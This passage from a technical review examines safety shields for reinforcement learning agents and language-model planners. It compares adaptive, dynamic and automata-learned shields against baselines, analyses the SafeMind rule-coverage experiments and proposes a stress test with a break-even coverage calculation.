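Too much caution can stop the shield from improving, because an action the agent never takes produces no data. On 5% of steps, the agent therefore picks a random action from the full list, including actions the shield would block. When it could pick only from the allowed actions, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But this exploration means that the agent is not strictly protected during training. In an episode of 100 steps, it has a 99.4% chance of taking at least one step without the shield.

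#### What a shield with the true model adds to the comparison

The paper compares the adaptive agent with an unshielded agent and with an "oracle", an agent whose shield uses the true probabilities. It repeated each experiment 100 times. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, which can drag it in. Later checkpoints are more dangerous, and the agent can leave early through an exit. These are the results for the final policies:

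| Agent | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Adaptive shield | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| Shield with the true model | 4.5% | 19.86 |

The last two agents use the same learning algorithm and the same safety threshold, so the gap between them comes from having to learn the probabilities. The adaptive agent was about as safe as the one with the true model but earned 11.6 points less reward, which a better model could in principle recover. The true-model agent earned 10.5 points less than the unshielded one because of this shield's safety limit, and a better model would not recover those points.

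Without the true-model agent for comparison, readers might blame shielding for all of the lost reward and miss that the adaptive agent could have done much more of the task at nearly the same risk.

However, the true-model agent isn't an upper limit on every measure. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the adaptive agent earned slightly more reward by taking slightly more risk. Its shield had more data on the states it visited often, so its ranges for them were narrower and they looked safer than less familiar states. The true-model shield also has correct rules and perfect information about the current state, so the comparison doesn't measure the effects of missing rules, false rules or bad grounding.

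The unshielded agent is a weak baseline. It had a penalty for violations, but the paper doesn't report tuning that penalty, and the comparison didn't include a Lagrangian agent. The 95-point difference in unsafe episodes therefore doesn't measure a safety gain over a well-tuned standard method. The shielded and unshielded agents also differed in task success.

A good model is also of limited use if the shield doesn't look far enough ahead. With a look-ahead of six steps, 47.1% of the adaptive agent's episodes near the gravity well were unsafe. This fell to 21.5% with 25 steps, 4.0% with 100 and 1.5% with 200, but the reward fell too, from 24.61 to 1.24. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed risk. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the rewarding road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, it took the safe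 road and no episodes were unsafe.

Other shields may tolerate a wrong model better. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* simulates safe courses of action and chooses among them based on the results. In small grid worlds, it coped with differences between the simulation and the real environment without further training. Heck and colleagues note that their own shields could provide provable safety with a learned model, but only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

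### Shields learned from experience alone

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that, unlike the adaptive shield, does not need a list of possible results at the start. The program arranges the agent's past sequences of actions and observations in a tree, then merges branches that appear to continue in the same way. If driving forward from one point led to a crash, the merged model may predict a crash from a similar point that the agent has never tried. The program repeatedly rebuilds the shield from this model.

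The program treats an action as safe until there is evidence against it, since otherwise the agent could never explore. The delivery agent would therefore have to hit a pedestrian, or do something the program classes as similar, before the shield could help.

The experiments covered seven tasks, with 30 runs for each method. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour fell 20%, from 6,996 without a shield to 5,623 with one. In a car-racing game, it fell by about 77%. Some of this reduction may come from counting failures by episode. Every agent trained for a fixed number of steps, and shielded episodes tended to last longer, so shielded agents probably had fewer episodes in which to fail.

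Safer training didn't always produce a safer agent. In the grid world, the shielded agent was safe in 73% of test episodes and earned an average reward of 0.07, while the unshielded agent was safe in 80% and earned 0.37. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had generalised too far from bad experiences and blocked useful exploration. A false rule that only makes the agent needlessly cautious during training can therefore lead to harm later, because the agent has learned less. In a taxi task, however, the shield raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

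Their method assumes that nothing happens by chance once the agent and its surroundings have each made a move. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn models with probabilities instead. They tested agents on 24 slippery grids with pits, repeating each experiment 30 times. The benefit depended on the layout:

- **Pits close to the direct route.** On the three smallest maps, the shield made almost no difference. On larger ones, shielded agents started reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed roughly twice as long. On the two largest, unshielded agents still didn't reach it consistently after 30,000.
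- **Pits further from the best route.** The shield made almost no difference on maps of any size, because the agents found safe paths without it.

During training, the shield assumes that an untested action leaves the agent as safe as before. Tappler and colleagues also propose a stricter rule for the final shield, which would treat every untested action as a violation. This may prevent harm once the agent no longer needs to explore, but a robot in a new town might find most of its moves blocked.

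### Changing what the rules cover

*SafeMind* (2025) reports a rare controlled test of how missing rules affect agents. The agents are language models that plan household tasks from a written instruction and an image. They don't use reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how missing rules affect learning by trial and error.

The agent looks up relevant safety rules in a collection of 300. Each is a sentence with a cause and a consequence, such as a warning that water near electronic devices can cause a short circuit. The experiment kept the agent and the number of rules the same and changed only where the rules came from. One collection came from tasks with dangerous instructions, such as pouring hot water near a dog. Another came from tasks that the surroundings make dangerous, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. The next came from tasks that are dangerous in the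 wrong order, and the last was an equal mixture. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the agent broke no safety constraint:

| Source of the rules | Dangerous instructions | Dangerous surroundings | Dangerous order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 58.6% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| Surroundings | 41.0% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| Order | 32.4% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Mixture | 56.2% | 76.6% | 77.6% |

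Replacing the rules about instructions with rules about order reduced safety on dangerous instructions by 26 points. Success on the safe versions of those tasks stayed between 84.5% and 88.2% with all four collections of rules, so someone who tracked only task success would not have noticed the missing rules.

The mixture was the best collection overall, but some of its advantage may be luck. On dangerous-order tasks, it beat the specialised collection by 7 points, despite having only a third as many rules on that subject. The benchmark contains 498 of these tasks, and writing 300 rules from them left at most 198 for the test, so few that a 7-point difference could easily arise by chance.

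Rules from the wrong category still seemed to help. The agent with rules about order was safe on 32.4% of dangerous instructions, compared with 18.6% for a version without rules or safety checks. But the agent with rules also had a component that checked its actions before it carried them out, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. The results also depend on which dangers GPT-4 can detect, because it judged whether each plan was safe.

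### A stress test for guided agents

*SafeMind* changed one part of the knowledge and kept the rest fixed. Researchers could test a guided reinforcement learning agent the same way, starting with correct knowledge and damaging it in steps until the agent is no longer safer than a tuned baseline.

1. **Fix the comparison.** Tune a Lagrangian baseline, set a minimum delivery rate and choose a measure of harm that doesn't use the rules or the agent's sensors.
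2. **Delete rules.** Remove 10% of them, then 20%, and so on. Make several random selections at each level, because losing the pedestrian rule matters more than losing the rule about dogs.
3. **Flip facts.** Reverse 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of them. Test flips that permit something dangerous separately from those that forbid something safe.
4. **Add sensor noise.** Raise the rate of misses and the rate of false alarms separately. Include errors that persist from one step to the next, like a camera's failure to see dark clothing.
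5. **Distort the model.** Change the probabilities that the shield uses, but leave the simulator as it is.
6. **Combine faults.** Repeat the test with two or more kinds of damage at once.

The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* would make the fifth step simple on small grids. It automatically writes the shield's model in human-readable form, so a researcher could halve the probability of slipping in the model without changing it in the game.

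The third step would also show a weakness of ontologies. If an ontology wrongly states that steel isn't a metal, every rule about metal fails for steel objects, whereas an error in a flat list affects only one entry.

The result depends on the information the baseline receives. If it receives the same damaged rules as a cost signal, the test shows whether a shield or a cost signal works better with them. If its cost signal comes from a bumper sensor that registers every collision, the test shows whether incomplete rules are still better than learning from recorded collisions. A company choosing between the two methods needs the second comparison. In both versions, any sensor the agents share must have the same noise for each agent.

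Researchers should damage the knowledge before training in one set of runs, to represent rules that were always incomplete, and after training in another, to represent a camera that gets dirty in use. Testing six levels of damage for each of the four faults, with ten seeds each, would take 240 training runs, not counting any repeated selections or combinations, which is manageable on a small grid.

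#### Finding the break-even point

Suppose an agent trained on reward alone causes harm on 100 of 1,000 trips, a tuned baseline reduces this to 40, and all the agents deliver equally often. If the sensors detect 95% of the hazards that the rules cover, the coverage calculation predicts these results:

| Harm covered by the rules | Harmful trips, guided agent | Gain over the tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|
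| 100% | 50 in 10,000 | 350 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 145 in 10,000 | 255 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 240 in 10,000 | 160 in 10,000 |
| 70% | 335 in 10,000 | 65 in 10,000 |
| 60% | 430 in 10,000 | −30 in 10,000 |

The guided agent loses its safety advantage over the baseline when coverage falls to 0.60/0.95, or about 63%. Combined faults can remove the advantage at higher coverage. With 70% coverage, the guided agent is still safer than the baseline, but if the sensors also detect only 85% of covered hazards, it prevents 59.5% of the harm, slightly less than the baseline's 60%.

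A real test could give a different curve from the calculated one. A guided agent that also loses reward for collisions may learn to avoid hazards that its rules omit. But if the shield steers an agent towards those hazards, the agent will do worse than the calculation predicts.

A company needs to estimate its own rules' coverage before it can use the break-even point. It could collect accident reports from similar robots and check how many its rules would have flagged. If they would have flagged 40 out of 50, the estimated coverage is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. The whole interval lies above the break-even point of 63%, so the guided agent would probably keep some of its advantage, provided the sensors actually detect 95% of the covered hazards.
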